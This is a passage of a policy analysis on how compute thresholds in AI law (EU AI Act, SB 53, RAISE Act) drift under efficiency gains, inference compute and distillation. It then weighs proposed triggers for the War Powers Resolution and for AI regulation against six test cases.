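|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect against theft and hacking | Duties since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10²⁶ | Report large training runs and safety test results to the government | Issued October 2023, revoked January 2025 |
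| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶; the strictest duties also require annual revenue above $500 million | Publish information about new models, report critical safety incidents; large developers also publish a safety framework | Took effect January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶, with the same revenue test under amendments agreed at signing | Publish safety protocols, report incidents within 72 hours | Signed December 2025, with a start date of January 1, 2027 |

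The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models with "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has them. The developer can contest this, according to the law firm Freshfields, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold. The Commission also uses a much lower figure, 10²³ operations, to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose, which brings lighter duties on matters such as copyright.

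A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, even if training has not finished. Erben and colleagues estimate that companies are usually certain a model will cross it one to three weeks before the main training run begins. The Commission then gets early warning, but before the model has been trained enough to answer questions.

The rules on these models became enforceable on August 2, 2026, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reports. Lawmakers amended the Act that year, and it will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The 10²⁵ threshold seems to still apply, since the survey of compute rules in Ansari's *Beyond Training* (September 10, 2026) lists it as in force.

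The revoked American order also required cloud companies to report computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second with very fast connections between machines, as Ansari (2026) describes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. At full capacity, such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in under 12 days. The order set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because a model that designs proteins can be worrying at a size that would be unremarkable for a chatbot. Bommasani and colleagues list such differences between kinds of model among the established weaknesses of a single compute figure.

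### A model that slips under the line

Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text. The standard estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token. About two of these are used to run the text through the model, and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, had almost exactly these dimensions, and Meta put its training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁵. The example model is well over the European threshold but would need nearly three times as much compute to reach the American ones. It is therefore presumed to pose systemic risk under EU law but would not count as a frontier model under California's SB 53.

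Now suppose that researchers find better methods, so that the compute needed for the same capability falls threefold every year. To match the example model, a developer a year later needs 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is still over the line. After about 14 months the figure drops below 10²⁵. The general formula is

years until a capability slips under = log(compute ÷ threshold) ÷ log(yearly improvement)

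which here gives log 3.6 ÷ log 3, or 1.17 years. From then on, a company can train an equally capable model without meeting the trigger, and it need not even know that the law exists.

The threefold rate comes from research published in 2024. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses it to calculate that a model that needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 two years later. More recent estimates are mostly higher and much less certain.

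### How fast training becomes more efficient

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, made one of the most careful attempts to measure the rate. Any single test is a poor ruler over several years, because models soon get nearly everything right. The researchers therefore combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests and placed every model on one scale of capability. They then assumed that capability depends on training compute in this way:

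capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here *k* is how much a model gains from additional compute, and *b* is the quality of the methods. A comparison of models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe gave an average *k* of 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year.

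Ho and colleagues' range runs from one, meaning no improvement, to fifty. When they looked only at the models with the best methods at each date, instead of the most capable models, the central estimate was nine and the range was three to forty. Most of the uncertainty comes from *k*. Two generations of Meta's Llama models imply yearly improvements of four- or fivefold, but Llama 3.1 implies twentyfold, a result they regard with some suspicion.

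| Yearly fall in compute for equal capability | Where the figure comes from | Time for the example model's capability to slip under 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) | 22 months |
| 3-fold | The older standard estimate | 14 months |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 9 months |
| 9-fold | Ho and colleagues, models with the best methods | 7 months |
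| 60-fold | High end of the estimates in *The Closing Window* (2026) | under 4 months |

The best single estimate is nine months, though anything from four months to two years would be unsurprising. The difference matters less to a legislature than it seems to. Two years passed between the AI Act's entry into force and the day its rules on models became enforceable. If the compute needed for a given capability fell six-fold a year, it would have fallen 36-fold in that time.

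A single yearly rate may also be a poor description of algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to switching to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and to better balancing model size against the amount of training text. Both changes help large models much more than small ones. Part of what looks like steady invention may therefore be an effect of training with more compute, and a developer with a hundredth of the compute should not expect the same efficiency gains.

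*The Closing Window* points out that if efficiency keeps improving, people could eventually train a catastrophically dangerous model on a small, unmonitored cluster, or even on a single consumer graphics chip, and compute rules would probably become infeasible. This common worry is somewhat less urgent if the largest gains appear only at large scale, because that point would then be further off than a simple extrapolation suggests. But the same finding doesn't ease concern about the 10²⁵ threshold, because training runs of that size are large enough to benefit from the gains.

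### Computing at the moment of use

Training compute includes only the computation used to train a model. After training, the model can still perform better if it does more computation on each question, for example by writing out a long chain of reasoning or making many attempts. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of programming problem one time in ten, and a program can check whether a solution works. With 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 percent, although the model and its training compute have not changed.

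In Ansari's illustration, a capability that requires 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers immediately might require only 10²⁴ in one that uses repeated sampling or longer reasoning. This hundredfold reduction is not a measurement, and it would not apply to every task. Repeated sampling helps a great deal with code or mathematical proofs, where a checker can pick out a good answer, but it helps less with advice on a merger, where someone still has to judge which answer is right.

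None of the three thresholds Ansari examined, in the EU, the United States and Britain, includes inference compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a combined measure, a weighted sum of the logarithms of training compute and inference compute. With equal weights, a developer who cut training compute tenfold would have to increase inference compute tenfold to get the same score.

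The difficulty is deciding which inference to count. A model's total inference across all customers would measure its popularity more than its ability. Including the compute used on each question would make the measure a better proxy for capability, but the customer often sets that amount after release and can change it from hour to hour. The measure would then lose the main advantage of training compute, which is that the developer knows the number beforehand.

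Reasoning models owe part of their ability to additional training, which teaches them to use their extra working time during inference well. That training counts toward the compute total, but it can take very little compute for what it adds, so the reported total may barely rise while the model improves a lot.

### Distillation, fine-tuning and reuse

Distillation means training a small model, the student, on the output of a larger one, the teacher. For example, the 400-billion-parameter model above could be the teacher and write a trillion tokens of worked solutions. A developer could then train a 30-billion-parameter student on them.

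| Step | Operations |
|---|---|
| Teacher writes the text (2 × parameters × tokens) | 8 × 10²³ |
| Student learns from it (6 × parameters × tokens) | 1.8 × 10²³ |
| Total for both steps | 9.8 × 10²³ |
| Total if the count includes the teacher's own training | 3.7 × 10²⁵ |

The student may acquire much of the teacher's skill in the subjects the text covered. Its training compute is a tenth of the European threshold, or nearly four times the threshold if the teacher's training counts.

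If the teacher's training compute does not count, a company can sell much of a covered model's ability in a model that is not covered. But counting it would mean that a tiny program that learned to sort customer complaints from a large model's examples would be presumed to pose a systemic risk. A recital in the AI Act includes synthetic data generation in the total, which suggests that the 9.8 × 10²³ figure is the right one. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 instead covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million.

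Fine-tuning raises a similar problem when one company continues training another's model. Under the Commission's guidelines, the second company normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For the example model, that means more than 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. If the company cannot know or estimate the original figure and the model has systemic risk, it uses a third of the legal threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A company can therefore face a stricter limit simply because it doesn't know how much compute the original took.

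The one-third test would miss some important modifications. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20 percent of the compute for its R1 model on the later stage of training that taught it to reason, which is a quarter of what the earlier stage used. If a different company had done the later stage on the finished base model, it would have stayed under a third, even though this stage is what made R1 famous. The test is only indicative, and the underlying question is whether a modification significantly changes the model's capabilities or risks, so the Commission could still reach the right answer if it noticed the model.

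Ansari, summarizing work by Pistillo and Villalobos, adds two other methods: building a new model partly from components of existing ones, and enlarging an already trained model. In both cases the new developer benefits from computation that someone else performed. SB 53 partly addresses this by including the original training run and any later fine-tuning in its total. This covers a company that adds to a large model, but not one that starts with a small model and improves it using methods that need less compute.

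### What to count

Even for an ordinary model, two honest engineers can get different totals if one uses the formula and the other works from the equipment. For example, 16,000 H100 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations per second and doing useful work 40 percent of the time, perform 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 65 days. At 30 percent, the total drops to 2.7 × 10²⁵. Erben and colleagues found no standard method that works for every design, and suggest that regulators ask for both calculations. A large difference between them would be a reason to investigate.

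The formula can also give the wrong result if applied carelessly. DeepSeek's V3, the base model for R1, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens and has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion of them are used for any one token. The correct calculation counts only these active parameters and gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold. Counting all the parameters would give 6 × 10²⁵, far above the threshold.

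Other questions have no correct answer and call for a sensible choice. In some newer training methods, a model makes thousands of attempts at a problem and learns from the few that succeed. Most of the computation goes into the attempts, which look like inference but are made during training and for its sake. Erben and colleagues would by default count all computation that directly contributes to changing the released model's parameters, and allow exceptions for stated reasons. They also warn that every definition gives developers a reason to choose designs that meet its terms but defeat its purpose, so the definition of "cumulative compute" may need frequent reassessment.

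### When ordinary models cross the line

A fixed compute threshold can miss capable models that fall below it, but it can also catch more and more models that nobody regards as exceptional. The compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. At that pace, a threshold set at the level of the largest run would be only a tenth of the largest run about 17 months later. OpenAI's GPT-4, one of the most advanced models in the world when it came out in March 2023, used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations by Belfield's figures. Much less ambitious developers can now afford a training run of that size.

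Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably pass the European threshold in the coming months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. France and Germany wanted a higher number to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Some experts without that interest, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, agreed that the threshold needed revision. Bengio also supported letting developers rebut the presumption. Erben and colleagues recommended 10²⁶ because the current figure catches older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and a regulator can thoroughly examine only a limited number. They would aim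 to cover the 10 or 20 most advanced models.

*The Closing Window* concludes that a compute threshold must come down if developers can train catastrophically dangerous models below it. Belfield wrote that thresholds are supposed to rise, so that they affect only a few systems. Both are right, because they address different concerns. If the concern is whatever the leading companies are building, the threshold should rise with the largest training runs. But a specific ability, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon, stays just as dangerous when it takes less compute to produce, so a threshold meant to catch it should fall as training becomes more efficient.

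Ho and colleagues estimate that the most capable models improve by about 0.55 units a year on their capability scale, while a developer who never increased its training compute would still gain about 0.3 a year from better methods. The 0.3 gain is nearly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4o and its much larger GPT-4.5. So each year, a model trained with exactly 10²⁵ operations is more capable than the previous year's equivalent but further behind the leading models. A fixed threshold therefore becomes too high to cover every model above a given capability and too low to single out the leading ones.

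The wording of the AI Act favors the relative reading, since it compares a model's capabilities with those of the most advanced models. That supports a higher threshold. But the Act's stated concern is systemic risk, and the worst risks do not depend on which model is in the lead. Erben and colleagues partly answer this objection by arguing that a dangerous ability may become less dangerous as society builds defenses, sometimes with the help of other AI models. That is plausible for computer security, where defenders can find and fix the same flaws as attackers. The argument is less reliable where the defense is a vaccine that takes months to manufacture. Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would free the regulator from examining many unremarkable models, but it would also put the 3.6 × 10²⁵ example outside the presumption from its first day.

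### Substitution or drift

| Cause | What happens to the trigger | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| More efficient training | The same capability takes fewer operations | Drift |
| More computing at the moment of use | Capability rises after the count has stopped | Mostly drift |
| Distillation | The count may leave out the teacher's training | Drift or substitution |
| Fine-tuning and reuse | The second developer adds too little to qualify | Drift or substitution |
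| Choices about what to include | The same model gets a lower number | Narrowing by interpretation |
| Larger training runs | Ordinary models cross the line | Drift, toward covering too much |

The doubtful cases depend on motive, which is nearly impossible to observe. A company that distills a model to cut its electricity bill and one that does so to avoid the AI Act make the same product. Every method in the table except the choice of what to include would be worth using even if no law mentioned compute, because it makes AI cheaper or better. Most of the failure so far is therefore probably drift rather than deliberate avoidance, as it was when armed forces bought drones because they wanted aircraft that could stay in the air all day.

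If developers were deliberately keeping models under the threshold to avoid the law, an unusual number of models might fall just below 10²⁵, much as companies sometimes cluster just below the size at which a tax begins. Outsiders could easily miss such a cluster because many developers do not publish their figures. Where each company decides what to include in its total, a figure of 9.7 × 10²⁴ could be an honest count or could leave out some computation to stay under the threshold.

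### Hooker's critique and the case for a first filter

The main objections to compute thresholds predate most of the evidence. In July 2024 Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, published *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that thresholds in their existing form were shortsighted and likely to fail. One of her examples was that much smaller newer models, such as the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, outperformed Falcon, a 180-billion-parameter model from 2023. Llama 3 had about a twentieth of Falcon's parameters but used about a fifth of its training compute, because Meta trained it on far more text. A fivefold reduction in compute within seven months still supports her argument.

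Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler gave the best-known defense in the same year. They proposed using compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, but conceded that it should not settle how dangerous a model is or what precautions it needs. Regulators would decide that using capability tests and other evidence. The filter can be crude as long as it is cheap to apply and works early, because a regulator can examine any harmless model it catches and then clear it.

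Missing a dangerous model is a more serious mistake than flagging a harmless one, because nobody examines the models that the filter misses. Defending the compute threshold as a filter therefore also requires assuming that few dangerous models fall below it. This was a reasonable assumption in 2024, when the most capable models were, with few exceptions, also the ones trained with the most compute.

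Since then the evidence has mostly supported Hooker on the relationship between compute and capability. In February 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-4.5 as its largest model yet. It scores 2.09 on Ho and colleagues' scale, while o1-mini, a small reasoning model from the previous year, scores 2.16. Ho and colleagues found that every model to advance the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, and that a forecast made just before these models appeared would have slightly underestimated the next year's progress.

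DeepSeek's R1 is a more direct test of the filter. When it was released in January 2025, it performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many math and programming tests. The company's published figures and the 20 percent estimate for R1's later training suggest that the model took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, less than half the European threshold. The filter would therefore have missed one of the most capable and most discussed models of its year. Bommasani and colleagues use DeepSeek to argue against triggers based on a company's size, but the example also counts against triggers based on compute.

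Some defenders of the compute test concede its weaknesses. In a study for the Commission's research center, Heim and his coauthors write that the correlation between the compute used in the main stage of training and capability "has weakened". They add that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier. They still regard compute as the best measure available before release, because the alternatives do worse on the practical requirements.

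Defenders of compute thresholds have a case. Despite the new methods, capability in the data from Ho and colleagues still rises steadily with the logarithm of training compute. Erben and colleagues observe that companies have tended to use efficiency gains to train larger models rather than to cut spending. As long as that continues, the newest models from the richest developers will keep crossing any threshold a legislature is likely to choose. Ansari claims that training compute no longer determines capability at the frontier. That is correct if "determines" means that nothing else matters, but compute can work as a filter even if other things matter too. The filter reliably misses later models that match last year's frontier with a fraction of the compute.

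This has brought the two sides closer. Bommasani and colleagues concluded in 2025 that compute should not be the only test, and that if lawmakers use it at all, it may work best as an initial filter. Ansari finds a similar view emerging from the research on compute thresholds, including Hooker's paper. Hooker was right that the number would not stay fixed, and few of its defenders now argue that it is enough on its own.

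European law follows the filter argument more closely than California's SB 53 does, because the Commission can designate a model like R1 that falls below the threshold, and a developer whose model is above it can argue that the model is unexceptional. But the full set of duties begins with the presumption, before any closer review, so a mistaken presumption is expensive for the developer. SB 53 includes no power to designate models, so a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations is not a frontier model in California, however capable it is.

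## What a durable trigger should measure

Triggers based on danger to soldiers, the lack of a human reviewer, or training compute all depend on how someone does something, and engineers keep finding other ways to do it. A trigger could instead depend on who acts, what a system can do, or what happens to people as a result. Six cases from the earlier sections provide a fair test of these options. Four involve force: the Libya operation, the boat strikes, malware like Stuxnet, and autonomous sentries that the United States installs for an ally. The other two are an automated decision that an employee merely signs, and an AI model that stays below the compute threshold but gains ability from inference compute.

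### Jensen's amendment

Jensen would amend the War Powers Resolution in two places. The first change would make the statute cover the armed forces' "personnel, supplies or capabilities", where a capability is almost anything the forces do or use to produce a military effect. It would also add "effectuated" to "introduced", so that dormant malware in a foreign network would require notice when it took effect. The second change would extend the hostilities trigger to operations that violate a foreign nation's sovereignty.

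The first change settles whether "armed forces" means only people. Under it, sentry guns that the United States sold to an ally under its foreign assistance laws would not count as supplies, but if the American military installed its own guns in a foreign country, the president would have to report them as combat equipment.

The second change works less well. Jensen chose the word "violate" to exclude activities that the other country has agreed to, so the sentries would not start the 60-day clock just by being there. He also leaves "hostilities" undefined. The boat strikes happen in international waters, where no country is sovereign. A country might object to an attack on a boat flying its flag, but a boat with no nationality has no flag country to object. An amendment meant to bring remote warfare under the statute might therefore not cover the boat strikes. It might not even cover the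 Libya intervention, because the UN Security Council had authorized it and government lawyers could argue that force with the Council's approval doesn't violate any country's sovereignty.

The same wording could also cover much ordinary spying. A military hacker who alters files on a foreign ministry's server may well violate that country's sovereignty, although lawyers disagree about what counts as a violation. Because Jensen's hostilities trigger includes violations of sovereignty, a long hacking operation would start the clock and eventually need a vote in Congress. He argues that such violations can lead to war, which is a good reason to tell Congress about them but a weaker reason to require Congress to authorize each one.

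### Offensive strikes and rules of engagement

Julia Chen proposed a simpler trigger, "all offensive strikes". It would apply to civilians as well as soldiers, which would close the gap for contractors and the CIA. Chen argued that Congress's war powers were never limited to the military, citing the Constitution's provision for letters of marque, the licenses that once let private ships attack an enemy. Jensen replies that other laws already govern intelligence operations, and that the word "offensive" fits some new weapons badly. For example, a cyber defense might automatically strike back at an attacker's network.

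A president can also avoid Chen's trigger by describing a planned attack as defense, without changing the operation. In March 2016, American aircraft killed an estimated 150 people at an al-Shabaab camp in Somalia, and the Pentagon described the attack as defending American and partner forces. *War Powers far from a Hot Battlefield* (2019) describes how reliance on individual and unit self-defense has expanded significantly since 2001 and now extends to drone strikes far from any conventional front. President Trump likewise called the strikes on Iran in July 2026 "defensive".

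A commission led by two former secretaries of state suggested using "significant armed conflict" as the trigger. It defined this as any conflict Congress had expressly authorized or any combat operation lasting, or expected to last, more than a week. Senators John McCain and Tim Kaine introduced the proposal as a bill in 2014. Measuring duration spares Congress from debating every brief raid. But it also gives a president a reason to describe a long campaign as a series of short operations, and each boat strike ends quickly.

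In *Triggering Congressional War Powers Notification* (2010), Geoffrey Corn, a law professor and retired Army officer, proposed requiring notice to Congress whenever the executive approves rules of engagement that let forces go beyond self-defense on a particular mission. American forces always operate under standing rules that let them defend themselves. To go further, they normally need additional rules, such as an order declaring the members of a group hostile so that soldiers may attack them on sight.

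Corn's trigger has two practical advantages. The rules exist before the first shot, so Congress could learn of an operation before it begins. A president also has a strong reason to issue them, because soldiers who are unsure when they may fire are in greater danger. Jensen points out that this reason disappears with drones and malware, since withholding the rules endangers nobody. The trigger's reliability therefore depends partly on danger to soldiers, even though that danger isn't one of its criteria.

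Jensen's objection is right about autonomous weapons but goes too far for drones. A crew in Nevada still needs permission to kill people who are not attacking anyone. Congress could cover any order to use force beyond self-defense, even if it isn't called a rule of engagement. The order for the boat strikes would then qualify. This test works less well for a sentry gun, whose permission to fire may be a software setting, or for a commander who relies on unit self-defense and asks for no new order.

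Mansour (2026) argues in *Congressional Authority to Regulate Military Operations* that Congress may adopt rules of engagement by statute. If so, Congress could also define which military orders require notice, so that the Pentagon could not avoid giving notice by renaming a document.

### Defining hostilities by the force used

Congress could keep the word "hostilities" and define it, as Senators Chris Murphy, Bernie Sanders and Mike Lee proposed in a July 2021 bill. According to Just Security's *A Giant Step Forward for War Powers Reform*, the bill would treat any use of lethal or potentially lethal force as hostilities, even if it is intermittent. This would undercut the argument that strikes with pauses between them never amount to hostilities. Protect Democracy's *The Bipartisan and Bicameral Congressional Push to Rebalance National Security Powers* concludes that the Libya operation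 would without doubt have required authorization under the bill.

The *National Security Powers Act of 2021* (Bill Sponsor, 2021) exempted covert action intended to be non-lethal, which would probably have included Stuxnet. The exemption is defensible because a public vote would reveal a secret operation, but it would let the president destroy a great deal of property without one. The Senate never voted on the bill.

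Representative Peter DeFazio and ten colleagues had proposed a broader definition that March in the *War Powers Amendments of 2021*. Hostilities would include cyberattacks, refueling aircraft in flight and help with targeting. To rule out each of Koh's arguments, the bill would count force regardless of its intensity, "the scope of the mission", the risk of American casualties or the risk of escalation. The forces covered would include contractors, any government agency and the capabilities they use. The president would also have to consult Congress before substantially increasing the military capabilities of combat-equipped forces already in a country, even if the number of soldiers stayed the same.

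This definition could cover all four of the war cases, but it is too broad. It also lists "intelligence sharing" as a form of hostilities, which the resolution would allow only with Congress's authorization or in a few emergencies. Helping an ally choose targets is close enough to fighting that a vote seems reasonable. But warning the same ally that a missile is heading for one of its cities is also intelligence sharing, and few members of Congress would want to vote on that.

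Two proposals from 2026 show how easily drafters return to the old wording. One, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to H.R. 7148* (2026), which Representative Melanie Stansbury offered weeks after the attack on Venezuela, defined hostilities partly as confrontations with "active exchanges of fire", the language of the 1975 letter. The amendment also covered violations of another nation's sovereignty, but it would be a poor tool against the boat strikes, because the people on the boats don't shoot back and the strikes take place at sea.

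*Limiting the Conflict in Iran*, from the Office of Rep. Tom Barrett, describes his proposal for a temporary authorization for the Iran war with a fixed end date, reports every 30 days and a ban on "boots on the ground". The end date would have constrained any kind of war, but the ban on ground troops would have had little effect on one fought largely from the air.

### Two notice laws

Congress has already passed two laws whose triggers depend mainly on the kind of operation. Under section 130f of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the secretary of defense must notify the defense committees in writing within 48 hours of a lethal or capture operation outside a declared theater of active armed conflict. The duty also covers operations outside such theaters in self-defense or in defense of foreign partners. Neither calling the Somalia strike defensive nor using a drone would have avoided the notice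 requirement. The law's weak point is that the executive could exempt operations in a region by declaring it a theater of active armed conflict.

Section 395 covers sensitive military cyber operations, which the armed forces carry out against a foreign terrorist organization or a country with which they are not in publicly acknowledged hostilities. An operation qualifies only if planners have rated at least one of several risks, including collateral effects, political retaliation and unintended detection, as medium or high. Covert action is exempt, so the law would cover an operation like Stuxnet only if the military ran it under its own authority.

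The reference to hostilities in section 395 has the useful side effect of giving officials a reason not to read the term narrowly. If they deny that the United States is in hostilities with a country, they may avoid the War Powers Resolution, but their cyber operations against that country become more likely to require notice.

Neither law sets a deadline for ending an operation, which is probably one reason Congress could make them so broad. A legislature can accept a wider trigger when the duty attached to it is light. An unnecessary notice takes a few hours of staff time and doesn't risk stopping a useful operation, as an unnecessary 60-day clock might.

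### What to measure in AI

Bommasani and colleagues sort AI thresholds into four groups, according to whether they measure the developer, the cost of the model, the model itself or its impact. By default, they advise choosing the measure closest to the purpose of the law. If legislators want to protect startups from paperwork, for example, they should measure company size.

Company size is a poor measure of danger from AI. American rules on recording workplace injuries partially exempt businesses with ten or fewer employees, which makes sense because a small firm has few workers to injure. But an AI company with few employees can still build a model that millions of people use. DeepSeek was one example, and even OpenAI and Anthropic could look small by the usual business measures in 2025. A size threshold would also cover a large supermarket chain that was only trying out a chatbot.

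Spending shares some of compute's advantages, because a developer knows its budget in advance. California's vetoed SB 1047 set a threshold of $100 million in training costs. But prices vary between developers and over time, so a discount on computing could bring a model under a spending threshold without making it any safer. Training costs also leave out inference compute, as training compute does.

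A capability test measures something much closer to the concern, such as whether a model can find unknown flaws in software. A 2026 Senate text published by govinfo uses this approach for AI that can improve itself, covering systems that could do so in a way that creates "a reasonable risk" of other listed harms. That wording would cover a model built with very little compute, but someone would have to judge what counts as a reasonable risk.

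Impact can mean how many people use a system or what it does to them. The EU's Digital Services Act places stricter duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A similar threshold for AI would cover models that many people depend on, but it would miss a dangerous model with a hundred users. Developers of downloadable models may also not know how many people use them. Bommasani and colleagues add that the type of use matters, since a hiring system can affect someone's life more than a popular translation app does.

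An effects-based trigger for automated decisions could apply whenever software scores a person or makes a recommendation about them and the result is a refused loan, a lost job or a similar harm. It would apply whether or not an employee signed off on the decision.

### The candidates and the six cases

The table compares the war triggers on the four cases involving force and the AI triggers on the other two. "Stuxnet" stands for any similar operation.

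| Trigger | Catches | Misses or leaves in doubt | Wrongly includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen: capabilities and sovereignty | Stuxnet, if the military ran it | Libya and the boat strikes; the sentries need a report but start no clock | Spying and minor hacking |
| Chen: all offensive strikes | Libya, Stuxnet | The boat strikes, if the president calls them defensive; the sentries | Brief raids, such as a hostage rescue |
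| Corn: mission-specific rules | Libya, the boat strikes | Stuxnet, the sentries | Routine patrols that need extra rules |
| 2021 Senate bill: lethal force | Libya, the boat strikes, the sentries once they fire | Stuxnet | A few shots at an embassy gate |
| 2021 House resolution: force of any kind | All four | Very little | Warning an ally about a missile |
| Section 130f: lethal operations | Libya, the boat strikes, the sentries once they fire | Stuxnet, and lethal operations in a declared theater | Little, since it requires only notice |
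| Section 395: risky cyber operations | Stuxnet, if the military ran it under its own authority | Libya, the boat strikes, the sentries | Little, since it requires only notice |
| Developer size | Signed decisions at large companies | Signed decisions at small ones; models from small developers | Large companies trying out AI |
| Training cost | Neither AI case | Both | Expensive models with ordinary abilities |
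| Capability test | The model, if testers give it enough inference compute | The signed decision, which simple software can produce | Capable models that are already well protected |
| Number of users | Neither reliably | Signed decisions from little-used software; the model until it becomes popular | Popular, harmless apps |
| Effects on people | The signed decision | The model, until it does harm | Decisions in which the software hardly mattered |

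Two of the most useful triggers, lethal force and effects on people, specify a narrow result but apply regardless of the means. "Killing people abroad" is a much smaller category than "using military capabilities", yet it covers killing by a drone, a contractor or a sentry gun, provided the law also defines whose acts count. The House resolution covers so much ordinary cooperation with allies because it is broad about both means and results.

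No single trigger works for both AI cases, because they raise different concerns. A signed decision that wrongly takes away someone's job is harmful even if the software behind it is only a simple scoring formula. A powerful model can be dangerous before anyone uses it to decide anything.

### Effects known too late

The main objection to effects-based triggers is that the law applies only after the harm. This is a bigger problem for some activities than for others. In the boat campaign, the first strike killed people, so a trigger based on killing would have started the clock on the first day. A legislature that learns of one strike can still prevent later ones. If someone uses an AI model to start an epidemic, learning about it afterwards is much less useful.

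Stuxnet presents the same problem in war. Malware can do its damage long before anyone recognizes it as sabotage, and Jensen notes that almost two years passed before analysts could attribute the attack, and even then not with certainty. But the officials who ordered such an operation would know what they intended to destroy, so a duty to report can start from that knowledge, well before the public knows anything.

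Lawmakers can also base a trigger on expected effects, as Section 395 does with its risk ratings. The American Clean Air Act requires permits for certain factories that emit more than a set amount of pollution or have "the potential to emit" it, so a factory can need a permit before it has polluted anything. But the people who want to go ahead often make the estimates, so a planner who would prefer not to notify Congress can rate the chance of retaliation as low.

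For harms nobody predicted, Bommasani and colleagues recommend adverse event reporting, which requires developers to report certain harmful incidents and allows users to do so. Regulators then don't have to list every possible cause in advance. But even mandatory systems can miss many incidents, as happens with vaccine reactions, and someone has to read the reports. Running mandatory cyber incident reporting in the United States could cost billions of dollars over ten years. Bommasani and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a tightly defined set of harms, since broad criteria can produce so many trivial reports that the important ones are hard to find. American banks' cash reports illustrate this risk, since nobody opens most of them.

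### What a capability test can miss

Bommasani and colleagues compare capability thresholds to the 100-parts-per-million limit on lead in children's products. A laboratory can measure the lead in a toy, and the toy contains the same amount in a child's bedroom. A model's ability depends much more on the conditions of the test, including the tools, instructions and inference compute the model is given.

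Suppose a law applies when a model can solve at least half of a set of dangerous programming problems, and the model solves each problem in one attempt out of ten. A test that allows one attempt per problem gives a score of about 10 percent, so the law does not apply. If a program can check the answers, seven independent attempts per problem raise the expected score to about 52 percent (1 − 0.9⁷), so the law applies. Both scores are accurate, but the single-attempt score is a poor guide to what a customer who can pay for seven attempts could do.

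A law can fix this by requiring tests at the highest inference setting that customers can buy, and new tests when the developer raises that setting. This would catch the model in the sixth case at release or when it gained the additional ability. Downloadable models are harder to test because their users can spend as much on inference as they like. The tester would have to choose a budget that a serious attacker could plausibly afford.

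A low score is also weaker evidence than a high one. If a model fails 300 independent attempts at a dangerous task, its true success rate could still be about 1 percent, since a model with that rate would fail all 300 about 5 percent of the time. At that rate, a user who made another 300 attempts would have about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Tests also cover only the dangers their designers thought of.

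Developers can make a capability test less reliable by training a model on similar questions, by training it to refuse them while it still has the ability, or by choosing a weak test. Outside testers and unpublished questions would reduce some of these problems. Bommasani and colleagues consider capability thresholds promising but note that it is still unclear which tests to trust. That is a good reason not to rely on a test alone, but measuring compute has a larger problem, because it may miss the ability even when the developer counts compute honestly.

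### "Any of these" and "all of these"

A law that uses several conditions must specify whether an operation has to meet all of them or just one for the law to apply. If one is enough, someone trying to avoid the law has to avoid every condition, but if all are required, they only have to avoid whichever is easiest to avoid.

Koh acknowledged that his answer on Libya might change if any of his four limits were missing, so exceeding any one of them might have been enough to start the clock. Under the test in effect used by the anonymous official who defended the boat strikes, the clock would start only if Americans were in danger, so an operation could exceed the other three limits without starting it.

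Stansbury's amendment defined hostilities as any confrontation with exchanges of fire "and" any confrontation that violates sovereignty. The natural reading is that either kind counts, but a government lawyer could argue that a confrontation has to be both. Writing "or" instead would have removed the doubt.

California's SB 53 applies its strictest duties only to developers that exceed both its compute threshold and its revenue threshold. The revenue threshold protects young companies from expensive paperwork, but a company with no revenue could train one of the world's most powerful models and owe only the lighter duties.

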